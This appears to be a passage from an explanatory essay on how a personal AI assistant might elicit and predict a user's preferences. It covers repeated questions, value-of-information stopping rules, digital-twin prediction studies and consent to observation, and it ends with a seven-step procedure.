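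Some general wishes may last long enough that the assistant rarely has to ask about them again. When Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That figure may overstate how little had changed, because Eckman and colleagues note that people who see an old answer tend to say it still applies, and almost half of Kirk's participants edited their statements when given the chance. When the assistant does check again, it should ask a fresh question before showing Anna her old answer.

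**Holding back some topics** can help a company detect attitude changes, though it doesn't prevent them. For each user, the company could randomly choose a topic to leave until the end, then compare the answers with those of users who had already discussed it. The experiments on repeated opinions used the same method. Meanwhile, the assistant has less information about the missing topic, and the comparison will miss some of the effect if questions about one topic also change attitudes to another.

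**Repeating a few easy questions** can reveal careless answers. If one job is three units better for Anna than another in the Bradley-Terry model, her answers to the same question asked twice will disagree only about 10% of the time, so a reversal suggests carelessness. A reversal on the close choice between her two jobs would be much weaker evidence. Repeating an easy question is also less likely to strengthen an unsettled attitude.

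**Giving early answers more weight** reduces the effect of drift or adaptation if the assistant wants to know Anna's original attitude. Suppose she has answered 20 questions in the drift model. If each answer counts 15% less than the one before, the expected squared error is 0.147, compared with 0.276 for a plain average of all 20. But a plain average of her first ten answers would have given 0.151, so the last ten questions barely reduced the error. Weighting is therefore more useful for an assistant that has already asked too much than as a reason to keep asking. No one has measured its benefit with real people whose attitudes drift.

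Anna should also be able to say that she has **no opinion**, so that she doesn't have to invent one and then defend it. In one labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of people chose "don't know", and the option did not change the overall distribution of labels, although survey researchers have long worried that people would use it to avoid thinking. People might use it more for questions about themselves, but the assistant would learn from an honest "I don't know" that it should be careful about acting on Anna's behalf.

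### Stopping when the answer would not matter

Every question the assistant leaves out avoids all the effects it might have had. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a way to decide which ones to leave out:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

The agent asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose the agent thinks an extra hour at home is equally likely to be worth $4,000 or $6,000 a year to Anna. If a job that gives her two extra hours at home pays $7,000 a year less, she gains in both cases, so asking is pointless. If it pays $10,000 less, she either loses $2,000 or gains $2,000. A perfectly reliable answer would be worth $1,000 on average, because the agent would recommend the job only when she gains. If her answer is right only 73% of the time, the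 question is worth $460 on average.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with simulated users. In one test, an agent prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given other simulated users' preferences as examples, the agent satisfied 56–59% of its users' preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about half, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

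A question could not change these users' minds, so the test shows only that many questions were unnecessary. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let designers set a penalty for each question, but they meant it to cover burdens such as the effort of reading and answering. An assistant should also count the risk of influencing the person. If it put the expected harm from influencing Anna at $500, it would not ask the question worth $460, but that harm is difficult to estimate.

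When an action is easy to undo, the assistant can act first and let Anna correct it. In a second test, where users could correct the agent's answers, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their agent needed fewer questions and corrections in total. But Eckman and colleagues report that people who check suggested labels may trust them too much and leave errors in place. The assistant can therefore reasonably act first when choosing which advertisements to show Anna, but not when declining an offer.

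Anna could also decide for herself when to stop answering questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users who will answer only a limited number of questions, then tests them with real users who can stop at any time. Letting people stop should limit fatigue, but it won't protect them from changes they don't notice.

### What people choose and what they mention

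Watching what Anna does avoids the effects of asking her a question, but behaviour is often ambiguous. She might spend an hour reading about a job because she likes it, or because she is trying to work out what is wrong with it. Kirk and colleagues compared people's explicit preferences among the four models with their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote to it. Behaviour matched people's explicit favourite only about 30–39% of the time, when chance would give about 25%, while their ratings and the amounts they said they would pay agreed 72% of the time.

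Her unprompted remarks may be more useful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people in the PRISM collection said they wanted from an AI with how they rated 29,347 replies. Participants first rated the importance of seven general qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe. In each conversation, they then rated replies from up to four models to the same message.

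Reply length, which was not mentioned in the initial survey, had the strongest link with the ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with other measured features held constant. Replies with lists and headings also scored higher, and those with refusals or disclaimers scored lower.

Chen and colleagues devised a text measure for each of the seven qualities. For safety, it was the number of cautionary phrases. On average, people who considered a quality more important did not give significantly more weight to its measure, but they did tend to favour models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. People seem to have known what they valued in general, but their survey answers didn't reveal which concrete features of a reply would please them.

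Written feedback was more informative. PRISM participants were asked to comment on each conversation, but not specifically on length. Those who more often asked for shorter replies in comments on their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This was also true when Chen and colleagues counted only comments on earlier conversations. Their method for finding these requests missed about four in five, so the comments may contain more information than it captured.

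This information still did little to improve predictions. A model based on everyone's ratings ranked pairs of replies correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities had no detectable benefit. A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, gained 1.11 points. People had stable individual tastes, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to measure those tastes accurately.

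Developers may therefore gain more from improving the shared model than from questioning each user when judging ordinary chatbot replies. But Anna's choice of job probably depends more on her own circumstances. If she mentions that she can't work on Thursdays, the assistant learns something it might never have thought to ask about. What the assistant has shown her still influences such remarks, and making them may strengthen her view.

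### Predicting a person's answers

An assistant could also have a language model predict Anna's answers. This avoids interrupting her at the time, but the model needs some information about her first. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected surveys and two-hour interviews from 1,052 Americans. In the 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict the participants' answers to other questions about their lives and opinions.

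| What the model knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographic details helped very little. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of their answers matched their first ones. A fifth of the interview provided about three-quarters of its benefit, so a shorter one might be enough. But everyone had completed the full two-hour interview, so any effect it had on their attitudes had already occurred.

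The extra information did not improve predictions of what people did in games with real money. They were no more accurate than assuming everyone would make the average choice. This is a serious limitation for Anna's assistant, which needs to predict which job she would take as well as what she would say about it.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, varied the amount of information more systematically, giving three models between 38 and 766 existing survey answers from each of 500 people in Germany. Accuracy, with partial credit for near misses, rose by an average of only 5.2 percentage points, and the first 182 extra answers made almost no difference. Questions chosen at random worked about as well as those on which people differed most. The extra answers were more useful for telling people apart, as the correlation between predicted and actual answers rose by about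 0.22 on average and reached 0.59 in the best case.

Other studies have found less benefit from personal information. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) used more than 500 answers per person to build "digital twins," models that imitate particular people. The twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers to predict their later ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that a model was nearly as accurate with no personal information (73.4%) as with demographic details (74.6%) or the full set of answers (74.8%). The twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they imitated. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that adding 500 of a person's answers to their demographic details did not improve accuracy (75.7% with the answers, 76.5% without).

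The results may differ because personal information helps most when it is about a subject similar to the one being predicted. Many of the digital twins' tasks had no obvious connection to the information given to the model, whereas Park and colleagues used survey answers about attitudes to predict other attitudes. If so, a few of Anna's remarks about past jobs could be worth more than hundreds of answers about her personality. Personal information can also make some predictions less accurate. When Xu and colleagues tailored a model to people's values, its accuracy on an opinion survey rose overall but fell by 3.7 points where the person agreed with the majority.

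Simulated people are better at reproducing averages than individual choices. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of their participants, and it ranked the four models in almost the same order as the real group did. But when given a person's conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, whereas the person's own ratings identified it 69% of the time.

Matching an average is not always enough to replace research participants either. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether digital twins could make up for a missing tenth of the participants in 12 behavioural studies. At the studies' actual sizes, the twins could not do this in any of the 12. An assistant can use predictions to choose a question or make a minor decision, but it shouldn't treat a predicted answer as if Anna had given it.

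### Permission to watch and predict

People can refuse to answer a question, but they may not know that an assistant is watching them or guessing what they would say. Kirk and colleagues asked people how acceptable they found different ways of personalising an AI. Methods that rely on explicit answers or ratings scored 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from other information. People were least comfortable with an AI using their physiological responses and psychological characteristics.

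If the assistant tells Anna it is watching, she may act differently, just as people walk more when they wear a pedometer. But if it doesn't tell her, she can't consent, and it may infer things she would rather keep private, such as an illness or trouble at home. The assistant should ask for permission and accept that some of the behavior it observes will be less natural.

Asking Anna for permission to read her emails can be worthwhile even if the assistant is almost certain she would agree, because a confident prediction doesn't count as permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs about what a user wants from its record of what the user has allowed. Only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change that record.

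### A procedure for a personal assistant

1. List the decisions the assistant may soon have to make, and drop any question whose answer could not change one of them.
2. Ask the person which existing information the assistant may use, such as past job applications or comments, and use nothing else.
3. Make a rough estimate from that information and from other people's answers, without showing it to the person.
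4. Ask the most important question first, in neutral words and before giving any advice. Accept "I don't know", and record the wording and date of every answer.
5. After each answer, ask another question only if it could improve the next decision by enough to justify the effort and the risk of influence. A cautious default is to stop after about five questions on one trade-off in a sitting, since the measured peaks in accuracy came after three to nine.
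6. If an action is easy to undo, take it and let the person correct it.
7. Before an action that is hard to undo, wait a day if possible, then ask one fresh question in a different form. If the answer conflicts with an earlier one, show the person both, explain what each would lead to, and ask which one they stand by.
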